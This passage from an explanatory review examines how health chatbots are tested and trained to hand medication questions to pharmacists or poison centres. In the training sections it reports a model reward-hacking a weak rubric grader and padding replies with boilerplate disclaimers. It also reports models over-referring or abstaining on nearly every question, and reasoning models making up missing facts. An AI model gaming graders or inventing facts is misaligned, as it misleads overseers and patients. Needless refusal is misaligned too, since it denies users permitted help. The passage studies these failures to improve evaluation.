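The team then compared these views with replies that ChatGPT and the psychiatry model MIND had given in mid-2025. A reply counted as a referral if it contained phrases such as "ask your doctor" or "your doctor will decide". Neither model's referrals correlated significantly with the psychiatrists' views (0.141 for MIND and 0.234 for ChatGPT).

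That doesn't show that the models refer at random. The psychiatrists wanted a referral to a doctor for nearly every question, which left little variation to correlate with, and 38 questions is a small sample. The coding also counted a stock line as a hand-off. The psychiatrists' high figure may partly reflect what the team asked them. Anyone taking escitalopram already has a prescriber, so "yes, mention it to your doctor" is an easy answer. It would be more useful to ask whether the person could safely act on the reply alone and, if not, whom they should contact and by when.

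Larger panels also disagree. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency doctors rated each of 667 cases on the four-level scale from the ChatGPT Health test, which ranges from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. The doctors disagreed too much on 217 cases, about a third, for the team to set a single right answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 doctors' judgements of chatbot replies. Doctors judging the same point disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, in 25.8% when the point concerned emergency referral, and in 30.0% when it concerned asking for missing information. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained very little of this. Missing information in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine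 medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

Test writers can therefore remove some disagreement by supplying the missing fact or by letting the panel choose "ask first" as the right answer. The effect is likely to be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Changed plans and later outcomes

Another possible standard is whether a consultation would have changed what the person did. After users read the chatbot's reply, a tester could ask what they plan to do, have a pharmacist advise them, and see whether the plan changes. The advice probably wouldn't change the plans of someone who wanted to know how escitalopram works, but it would change the plans of someone about to take ibuprofen with lithium.

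This comes closer to what a hand-off is for, but the result depends on the chatbot's reply as well as on the question, because a pharmacist may add a great deal to a careless reply but nothing to a careful one. The labels are therefore fine for judging a finished product, but testers can't reuse them for the next model. Testers would also have to ignore changes that don't affect safety, such as a switch to a cheaper brand.

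The third standard is what happened afterwards. The English study of NHS 111 calls used this standard when it checked who went to hospital within 24 hours. Outcomes are harder to dispute than opinions, but they can mislead. Someone who takes too much paracetamol, gets the antidote in time and goes home well looks in the records like someone who never needed to go to hospital. And if a chatbot allows a dangerous drug combination but the person happens to avoid harm, its answer looks correct.

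Serious outcomes are also rare. If a chatbot misses 50 needed hand-offs in 10,000 questions, and one miss in 100 leads to a hospital admission, testers would see about one such admission in every 20,000 questions. Harm from taking lithium with ibuprofen may take months to appear.

Experts will probably have to supply most of the labels, preferably using written rules such as the poison centres' thresholds. Testers could use changed plans to check a sample of those labels, and outcomes to look for serious misses the experts did not foresee.

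### Errors in 10,000 questions

Once each question has a label, testers can calculate sensitivity and specificity as they did for drug interactions, this time for whether the user needs a human. They can also calculate the share of hand-offs that were needed, which a pharmacist receiving them would notice, and a weighted error score, which adds up the mistakes and counts worse kinds more heavily.

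Suppose 10,000 people ask a question and 500 of them need a human. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity hands off 450 of the 500 and misses 50. It also hands off 950 of the other 9,500, so 450 of its 1,400 hand-offs, or 32%, are needed. The 2% threshold set earlier is based on a miss being 49 times as bad as an unneeded hand-off. At that ratio, the model's errors are together as bad as 50 × 49 + 950 = 3,400 unneeded hand-offs.

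| Policy | Missed | Unneeded | Share of hand-offs needed | Overall accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 50 | 950 | 32% | 90% | 3,400 |
| 96% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 20 | 1,900 | 20% | 81% | 2,880 |
| Always hand off | 0 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% | 9,500 |
| Never hand off | 500 | 0 | – | 95% | 24,500 |

Overall accuracy ranks the policy with the highest weighted error total first, as it did in the wisdom-tooth study. The share of hand-offs that were needed can also mislead. It falls from 32% to 20% between the first two rows, which the pharmacist would see as a decline, but the second policy misses 30 fewer people. That makes it the better policy if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as an unneeded hand-off, as it is assumed to be here. A developer who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad should choose the first policy, so a published total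 should come with the ratio used to calculate it and the raw counts.

The share of hand-offs that are unneeded also depends on how many users need a human. If half the questions in a test need one, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will have 10% of its hand-offs unneeded. If only 5% need one in real use, about two-thirds of the same model's hand-offs would be unneeded.

### Missed questions

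These counts have no category for a model that asks a question first. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask when they should, using part of CARE-Bench, which reveals a patient's information in stages. In September 2026, five models chose between asking, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care at 135 decision points. Asking was the right choice at 37 of them. GPT Sol asked at 10 of those 37, and the other models each did so at four or fewer.

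One of the five was Jev, a model built to return probabilities for a fixed set of choices. When the team asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it caught 36 of the 37 points but wrongly flagged 54 of the other 98. A stricter cut-off caught 26 and wrongly flagged 15. There is a trade-off between missed and needless questions, as there is with hand-offs, so a test should count both kinds of error. The team had switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, and the models might do better with it on.

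You et al. also show why good calibration isn't enough. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. A program that ignored the patient and always gave the overall frequency of each choice scored 0.009, which is almost perfect. Its probabilities were accurate on average but didn't help decide what any particular patient should do.

### What earns points on HealthBench

The best-known test of health chatbots is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and a language model generated most of them from situations that doctors had listed. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that there are 48,562 criteria, typically 11 per conversation, and that GPT-4.1 marks answers against them.

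Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points a reply earns divided by the most it could have earned, and a negative total becomes zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who built a clinical assistant called DR. INFO, work through an example in which a clinician's patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and has falling blood pressure. The criteria work like this:

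1. Telling the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences earns 10 points.
2. Never telling them to call for emergency help loses 10.
3. Mentioning fluids earns 7.
4. Giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8.

DR. INFO earned 7 points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 for not mentioning a call for help. Its total of −3 out of a possible 25 was counted as zero. If it had put the call for help in its last paragraph, it would have avoided the penalty but missed a separate 10-point award, for a score of 7/25, or 28%.

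Three of HealthBench's seven themes directly concern hand-offs. For the emergency referrals theme, doctors sorted conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and conditional cases. You et al. count 139, 134 and 180 conversations, respectively, where a clear majority of doctors agreed on the category. In a conditional case, a good reply either explains what would make it an emergency or asks for the missing facts. The context-seeking theme covers whether the model notices that an important detail is missing and asks for it. The uncertainty theme covers whether it admits doubt when the facts or the evidence are weak.

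In a total score, points on one criterion can make up for failing another. In a second example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician's tuberculosis patient is running short of oxygen. DR. INFO's reply got no points for emergency referral but full marks for not asking needless questions, so it scored 50% despite leaving out the most important advice. A reply can also earn points on HealthBench with a stock line. When a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to say more, a reply can meet one criterion by answering and recommending professional advice, without naming a service or a time limit. For hand-offs, the results on the referral criteria are therefore more useful than the total.

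On HealthBench's urgent cases, OpenAI reports error rates of 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 with thinking, so these cases can hardly distinguish between current models. They are also of limited use for measuring over-referral, because most of them need emergency care. Linzmayer and colleagues reused the emergency-referral conversations, and of the 250 with one clear level of care, 188 needed an emergency department and only 10 were suitable for care at home.

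### After HealthBench

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, uses real conversations. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and reports a score of 43.7% for replies written by doctors. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the score is adjusted for length. This helps with measuring hand-offs, because a chatbot could otherwise raise its score by listing every possible reason to call an ambulance. But the users in this test are clinicians, so it can't show whether a patient should see one.

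ClinConsensus, a Chinese test, scores replies more strictly. It sets 30 criteria per case and a minimum number that a reply must cover, which makes it harder for good style to hide an omission.

AcuityBench adds a comparison between what a model chooses and what it tells the user. Linzmayer and colleagues had 12 models pick one of the four levels of care, then reply to the same cases in an ordinary chat. A second model judged how urgent each reply sounded. These are the results for three of the models on 527 clear cases, in percentages:

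| Model | Too slow, picking a level | Too slow, chatting | Too urgent, picking a level | Too urgent, chatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 4.9 |

All 12 models recommended less urgent care in chat replies than when they chose a level from a scale. In emergencies, their replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentioned the emergency department only later. Some of the difference may come from the scale, which has no level for "today". The repeat of the ChatGPT Health test had the same problem. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 under-referred in 7% of these cases when choosing a level and in 26% when replying in a chat, so a developer who tested only the choice of level would have underestimated how often its chat replies under-refer.

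### Harm from what a reply leaves out

Another approach is to estimate how much harm a reply could do if someone followed it exactly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, including referrals. Failing to recommend a needed action is an error of omission, and recommending a harmful one is an error of commission.

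The main comparison in the latest version, from July 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that draw on medical sources. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Even the worst system was better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

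These percentages measure possible harm to patients whose doctors needed a specialist's opinion, so they don't apply to someone asking a chatbot about a headache tablet. The automatic marker was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it.

A reply can leave out something important whether or not it hands off. It might answer the question but omit an urgent referral, which is under-referral, or it might say "ask your doctor" but omit "don't take the ibuprofen tonight." *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions separately, from 0 to 4, which would capture the second kind of reply.

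NOHARM can also penalize unneeded hand-offs. One of its simplified examples treats sending someone with an uncomplicated urinary infection to an emergency room as harmful. But Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, not cost or crowding, so the test probably penalizes over-referral too little. Its weights for mild, moderate and severe harm are 1, 8 and 24. The team chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, not to judge how many needless trips are worth one prevented injury, so the 24 isn't an alternative to the 49 in the example above.

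### Two messages, one different fact

None of these tests directly measures hand-offs for medication questions, but together they suggest how to build a test that does. It could start with pairs of messages that differ in one decisive fact. For example, a person with a sore back asks about ibuprofen in both messages, but takes only vitamin D in the first and only lithium in the second. The model scores only if it answers the first and hands off the second, so a model that hands off every question, or none, scores zero.

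Scoring by pairs is much stricter than scoring single questions. Hou and colleagues gave 28 models the two halves of each medication-safety pair separately, so the models couldn't compare them. The models answered 63.6% of ordinary fixed cases correctly on average, but got both halves right in only 20.0% of pairs.

Language models can't reliably write the pairs unaided. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models made 900 attempts to change a medical case just enough to change its answer, and only 228 were valid. More than half of the failures left the answer unchanged. Pharmacists would have to check every pair. They should also write some pairs in which an irrelevant detail changes and the right reply stays the same, because every model in the NOHARM study did worse when such details varied.

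### Letting the patient hold something back

A test is too easy if it gives the model all the relevant details in one message. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) warns that automated tests may overestimate models by assuming that users know what to share, and in the British experiment with 1,298 adults, many didn't. The test user who takes lithium should therefore mention it only when the model asks about other medicines.

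*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure unneeded and missed hand-offs on a large scale. A simulated patient follows a script that sets out the facts, the worries and when to raise them, and the model has to ask about anything the patient doesn't volunteer. The model can also create a referral in a mock record system, so the test can catch a model that promises a referral but never makes it. To pass a case, the model has to make sound decisions, communicate well and use its tools correctly. The best model passed 23.4% of the public cases.

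The marking shouldn't reward a model just for asking questions. Models that asked more questions in TeleMedBench made better decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements, perhaps because their replies were longer. *PatientAgentBench* marks a model down for giving advice without asking anything, unless the patient clearly has an emergency. For example, someone whose throat is swelling after taking a tablet needs an ambulance before any questions about their other medicines.

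### Where, and how soon

TeleMedBench combines destination, specialty and urgency in one rating, so the rating doesn't distinguish a hand-off that goes to the right place too late from one that goes to the wrong place on time. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of replies to people who disclose mental health problems, separates some destinations, counting referrals to therapists apart from referrals to doctors.

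Suppose an adult feels well but has accidentally taken 5 g of paracetamol a day for three days. They should call a poison centre, or go to a hospital, now. Separate scores would look like this:

| Reply | Destination | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| "Call the poison centre now" | Right | Right |
| "Ask your pharmacist now" | Wrong | Right |
| "Call the poison centre if you start to feel ill" | Right | Too slow |
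| "Call an ambulance now" | More than needed | Right |
| "Speak to a health professional" | Missing | Missing |

A test that only checked for a referral would pass all five.

### How many cases, and whose

Pairs of test messages can show whether a model uses a fact, but they are a poor guide to how often it will hand off needlessly, because half of the messages need a human and the other half look deceptively similar. To measure unneeded hand-offs, testers need a random sample of real questions, most of which will be routine.

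A random sample has the opposite weakness: it contains too few dangerous cases. If a model misses none of 50 people who need a human, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such people without a miss, which means labelling 6,000 questions if 5% of users need a human. Evaluators can label fewer questions by collecting extra dangerous cases, measuring sensitivity on those and specificity on the random sample, and combining the two using the real share of users who need a human.

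Breaking the results down by patient group again leaves few cases to count. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that people over 65 account for only 4.6% of the queries in health benchmarks, although they visit doctors more than any other age group. Managing long-term illness makes up 5.5% of queries but 39% of doctor visits. Older people and those with long-term illnesses are the most likely to take several medicines. If a test had 500 cases needing a human and the same age mix, only 23 would involve someone over 65, and a model that missed none of those 23 could still have a true miss rate of about 12% for that age group. Testers should add cases for older people, children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease until there are enough to report a separate figure for each group.

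How a user writes can also affect the reply. *MIRA* (2026) used matched prompts that differed only in the user's apparent health literacy or language. In 510 of 2,160 literacy pairs, GPT-5.4's reply to the less literate version was one point worse on one of the marking scales, and in another 53 it was at least two points worse. One of those 53 replies left out a concrete criterion for making a choice and the medical reason behind it, both of which were in the reply to the more literate version.

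Gaps between languages can be much larger. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Compared with English, average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, but by 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu. The strongest commercial models lost far less accuracy than the open ones. Relying on machine translation for a test like this is risky, because scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu changed by 4 to 6 points on average after medical experts corrected the translations, sometimes up and sometimes down. A hand-off test also needs local pharmacists to set the right answers, because the right service to call varies by country.

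## Training a model to hand off well

The quickest way to change when a model hands off is to tell it when to do so. Training it on example conversations, graders' preferences or scored practice changes the model itself. A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model decide when to hand off.

### Telling the model

A system prompt is text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. It can list the events that call for a poison centre, or tell the model to ask about other medicines before it discusses a dose. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The developer optimises only the wording, usually by trying versions until the test results look acceptable.

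*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, when a question has none or lacks a necessary fact. In one example, a dog owner has a prednisone dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A system prompt describing such situations made models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem.

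An instruction can also make a model cautious everywhere, as DoseBench's one-sentence checklist did. And the same instruction affects models differently. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* gave three models identical definitions of deciding, asking and deferring, and 200 descriptions, many incomplete, of invented patients. At least two models chose different actions for 137 of the descriptions. When the description already contained everything on record, Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in half the cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again.

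### Conversations written by pharmacists

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects conversations with an ideal reply to each, then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. A pharmacist writing an example for the person with back pain would include the question about other medicines, the advice against ibuprofen once the person mentions lithium, and the call to the pharmacy.

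This trains the model to resemble the pharmacist, which isn't quite the same as training it to be safe. Writing "daily" where the pharmacist wrote "weekly" is a one-word difference, and the training doesn't account for the fact that this error could kill someone taking methotrexate.

The mix of examples matters as much as their quality. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on small models. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions with answers, Llama 3.1 8B never abstained on any of four tests. Another method, R-Tuning, replaces the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model seems unsure. On a set of biomedical questions, this cut wrong answers from 43.9% to 6.5%, but it also halved right answers, from 55.8% to 27.9%. On a multiple-choice test where the untrained model had got 81.7% right, the R-Tuned version abstained on 87.8% of the questions, apparently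 because it had learned to say "I don't know" without learning well enough when to say it.

The training data needs examples in which the user leaves out a necessary fact. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an open series of models, released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model better at abstaining on most kinds of question but much worse at it when the context lacked a necessary detail, perhaps because few of the training examples lacked one. Pharmacists could write their examples in pairs that open with the same message and differ in what the user reveals when asked. They should also include plenty of routine questions with a plain answer and no referral.

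### What graders like

Preference training only requires graders to pick the better of two replies. The developer then trains the model to produce replies that graders would pick.

A grader sees the reply but not what happens to the user afterwards. A grader who likes caution can always defend a referral easily, and doesn't see how an unneeded one burdens the user and the pharmacist. A model trained on these graders' choices learns to refer everyone, whatever they ask.

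A grader who values helpfulness will tend to prefer "yes, you can take two more" to "what else have you taken since yesterday?", because the first reply answers the question and the second seems to dodge it. If the user has also taken a cold remedy that makes two more dangerous but hasn't mentioned it, the grader can't mark the answer down for missing it. A model trained on enough of these choices will reassure people when it should ask them for more information.

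Training can also turn graders' mild preference for referrals into a model that almost always refers. Suppose graders prefer the referral 70% of the time on every question. In the usual mathematical model of preferences, the referral has a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training balances that advantage against a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty's weight at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a referral grow by a factor of e^(0.85/0.1), which is nearly 5,000. A model that originally referred one user in 100 would end up referring about 98. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical end point but moves in that direction.

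The best remedy is probably to show graders the whole case, including what the user takes and which service a pharmacist would choose, so that their preference can vary with the question. Graders also need a definition of a hand-off. In one emergency described in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two language models judging a reply classified it as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician thought the same reply didn't recommend any specific level of care, and that the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

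### The threshold inside a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores therefore determine when the model learns to hand off. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for scoring tests that also works as a training reward. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence the developer wants before the model answers.

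If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being correct, answering earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.98 the penalty is 0.98/0.02 = 49, so answering pays only when the chance of error is below 2%. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

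Many training rewards imply a much lower threshold. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then *t* is 0 and guessing never lowers the score. This may explain some of Kirichenko and colleagues' findings. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. Tülu also got worse at abstaining after its last training stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing fact.

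On MediQ, a set of medical questions in *AbstentionBench*, models almost never abstained when they should have. *AbstentionBench* tested only models from early 2025 or before, and its definition of abstention includes caveats, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots hand off. The warning about rewards still applies to anyone training a new chatbot.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which set the confidence threshold *t* at 0.5. In their best-known result, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. But a model with that threshold should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, which is acceptable for trivia but far too low for questions about lithium. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In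 Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

Raising the penalty to 49 creates a practical difficulty. If the model writes eight replies per question and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, 85% of those groups will contain no wrong reply, so most groups will give the model no example of the error the threshold is meant to prevent.

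Training can also fall into what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. Early on, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", so abstaining scores best in those groups. The model soon abstains on every question. Every reply then gets the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Their way out is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group. If any reply was right, abstaining costs as much as a wrong answer. If none was, abstaining earns the full reward. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the biomedical questions, in percentages, with a last column that applies the *t* = 0.98 scoring to them:

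| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 | −2,095 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9 | 65.6 | 6.5 | −291 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 | −157 |
| *KARL* | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 | −408 |

*KARL* has the best balance by its own measure, but a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat all four. The model tested is small and old, and a leading chatbot would do much better. Still, 98% is a demanding standard, and a developer who chooses it should check that the model can answer enough questions to be worth using.

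### Scoring where the hand-off went

A more basic flaw is that every handoff scores 0, whatever the person needs. Replying "ask your pharmacist" scores 0 both for someone within the paracetamol limit, who needs no referral, and for someone who has been overdosing for two days, who needs a poison centre. The rule also gives 1 to any correct answer, including one that reassures someone who took an overdose on purpose.

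Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore how bad an error is, what the user left out, and the option of asking a question. *KARL*'s reward doesn't solve this either, since it penalises abstaining whenever the model can produce the right answer. The model can easily produce the right answer about lithium and ibuprofen, but the person still needs a pharmacist. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) comes a little closer by rewarding "No Answer" only when the question has no answer, though it deals with questions about time, not medicines.

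A reward for medication questions could use the label that a panel of pharmacists gave each case:

| Reply | Nobody needed | Poison centre needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no hand-off | 1 | −49 |
| "Call the poison centre now" | −1 | 1 |
| "Ask your pharmacist today" | 0 | −20 |
| "Speak to a health professional" | 0 | −30 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and a panel should debate them. The second column gives different scores to replies that would otherwise all get a flat zero. Handing off to the wrong place still loses fewer points than not handing off, because a pharmacist can refer the person to the right place.

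Asking a question can also carry a penalty, such as 0.05. Suppose the only hand-off the user might need is to a pharmacist. A needed hand-off earns 1, an unneeded one 0 and a missed one −49, while answering a user who doesn't need a pharmacist earns 1. If *p* is the probability that the user needs one, answering now earns 1 − 50*p* on average and handing off now earns *p*. If one question would reveal whether the user needs a pharmacist, asking it earns 0.95 whatever *p* is. The model should then answer without asking when *p* is below 0.1%, hand off without asking when it is above 95%, and ask in between.

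Few questions resolve all the uncertainty, so the range in which asking is worthwhile is narrower in practice. The penalty for asking a question should be far higher in an emergency, because each question delays the ambulance. *MedRLM* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for choosing among four levels of care, which subtracts the burden on the health service and a penalty for delay from the expected benefit to the patient. The levels run from self-care to a specialist hospital and include neither a pharmacist nor a poison centre.

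### Training against a rubric

Developers can't write a program to check whether a free-text reply hands off well, so they have a second language model grade the reply against a rubric like HealthBench's. The total score becomes the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's score kept rising, but a growing share of the credit was undeserved. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

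Even the better grader couldn't compensate for what the rubrics left out. When judges from three models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges from the same models preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Criteria for including something carried about 90% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria for avoiding something carried less than 9%.

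Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can meet many safety criteria by adding a boilerplate disclaimer. If a rubric rewards recommending a professional and doesn't penalize needless referrals, a model trained against it will add the disclaimer to every reply. A rubric for hand-offs should deduct points for an unneeded referral, for listing several services and leaving the user to choose, and for telling someone to stop a prescribed medicine without speaking to anyone.

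The graders' most common mistake was to give full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, a grader might pass a reply on "Tells the user to call a poison centre immediately" even if the reply never says when to call. Splitting this into two criteria, one for whom to call and one for when, should help.

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of experts' time. Language models can write rubrics instead, but *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites evidence that these are still worse than the ones experts write. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reuses general criteria across questions, and its models did about as well as models trained on rubrics that people wrote for each question. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains on a part of HealthBench limited to points on which doctors strongly agreed, such as emergency referral. That makes the reward more reliable but leaves out the borderline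 cases, where medication questions are hardest.

### Practising on simulated patients

To teach a model to ask a question first and use the answer later, the developer can have another language model play the patient and score the whole conversation, because a rubric for single replies can't teach this.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,000 invented cases. The reward covered diagnosis, management and communication, with penalties for safety failures. Under difficult conditions, such as when patients withheld facts, training cut the rate of missed warning signs by 31%.

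One of the invented patients is a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips and no hives or itching. When the model asks what she takes, she says "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if asked directly. The name matters because ACE inhibitors can cause this kind of swelling. But the swelling has been getting worse since last night and could spread to her throat, so a good reward would train the model to send her to emergency care before asking about the pill. A reward based mainly on the diagnosis might teach it to ask about the pill first.

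A related study suggests a real risk that training will make a model's conversations too long. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Gemini model to interview psychiatric patients. Across 256 deliberately difficult presentations, under-triage of urgent risks fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, and recommendations of something the patient should not have fell from 6.2% to 0.8%. But when psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model. A psychiatric interview may need that many, but someone with a question about ibuprofen would probably leave long before the end.

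A developer who copies this method should report over-triage as well. The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews.

### A second model that decides

A developer can also train the chatbot to estimate a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining the chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) on training models to reason about their uncertainty.

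The Brier score, a common way to reward calibrated confidence, subtracts from the reward the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A model loses least on average by stating the true probability, but this incentive is very weak near certainty. A model that is right 98% of the time loses an average of 0.0196 if it states 98% and 0.02 if it states 100%. Only that difference of 0.0004 trains it to distinguish a 2% risk from none, as a 2% threshold requires. A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. Whichever score the developer uses, the model should state the probability that the user needs a human, rather than the probability that its answer is right.

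The estimate can come from a separate model that reads the conversation before the chatbot replies. Disagreement among several models is useful evidence for the estimate, but only if the developer collects their answers before they discuss the question. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that agreement after discussion gave almost no indication of which questions should go to a clinician. When three models initially split two to one and then agreed, their shared answer was right at most 63% of the time.

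A filter that checks only the finished reply is a weaker safeguard. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that such filters can't catch an omission, because the reply contains no harmful text. If the filter does find a problem, the chatbot has to write a new reply, because adding "see a pharmacist" below an answer that already approved two more tablets would only recreate the stock line.

### Learning to defer

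All these methods assume that the human can safely handle difficult questions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced learning to defer, which also accounts for how accurate the human is. The system learns which questions the human is more likely than the model to answer correctly, and defers on those.

Suppose a model gets 90% of blood thinner questions right and a pharmacist gets 97%, so the system should hand those questions off. Suppose also that the model identifies 80% of loose tablets correctly from a photo, and a pharmacist looking at the same photo identifies 75%. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty, like Chow's, would hand off the tablets first, while a system that has learned to defer would keep the tablets and hand off the blood thinner questions. In *Predict Responsibly*, systems that learned to defer were more accurate than systems that only rejected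 uncertain cases, when both handed off the same share of cases.

The number of mistakes is hard to train on because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replace it with a smooth loss and treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Training on each case raises the probability of the correct answer and, if the expert got that case right, the probability of "defer" as well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

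Each training case therefore needs the conversation, the pharmacist's decision, and an independent judgement of what was right. If the pharmacist's decision also serves as the correct answer, the pharmacist appears never to be wrong, and the system learns to hand off nearly every case. Studies that send actors into pharmacies are one source of realistic pharmacist error rates.

Pharmacists who judge a written chat also have less information than the pharmacist who takes the call, who can ask questions and look up the dispensing record. Data from written chats will therefore understate how well pharmacists do after a real hand-off, so a system trained on them will hand off too rarely.

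*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes versions with several experts, which could in principle choose between a pharmacist, a prescriber and a poison centre. They would need error data for each expert. The recent medical versions don't choose between several experts. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small text classifier defers to a version of GPT-5 rather than to a human. In *DoC* (2026), deferring means waiting to hear more of a consultation before suggesting a diagnosis to the clinician. In one case it correctly suggested a stroke or mini-stroke, but the clinician rated the suggestion neutral because it came too late.

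### What developers publish

OpenAI publishes details about the physicians who help it but little about how it trains its models. According to OpenAI, more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example replies, noting among other things where a reply should have been more cautious or encouraged someone more directly to seek care. Their feedback becomes rubrics, which OpenAI describes as a way to measure replies. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company uses "dedicated training" for health conversations but doesn't describe the method.

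The rubrics cover "appropriate escalation", which could mean penalising unneeded referrals as well as missed ones. Neither announcement gives the weights, so outsiders can't tell what referral threshold the training sets, or whether the rubrics are used as rewards. Both mention physicians but not pharmacists.

Google DeepMind's two simulation papers disclose much more about the method, including the patients, the reward and the remaining failures. But their systems are research prototypes that take a history and propose a diagnosis, and neither paper is about training a chatbot to decide whether a medication question needs a pharmacist.

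## What the pharmacist adds, and whether the hand-off arrives

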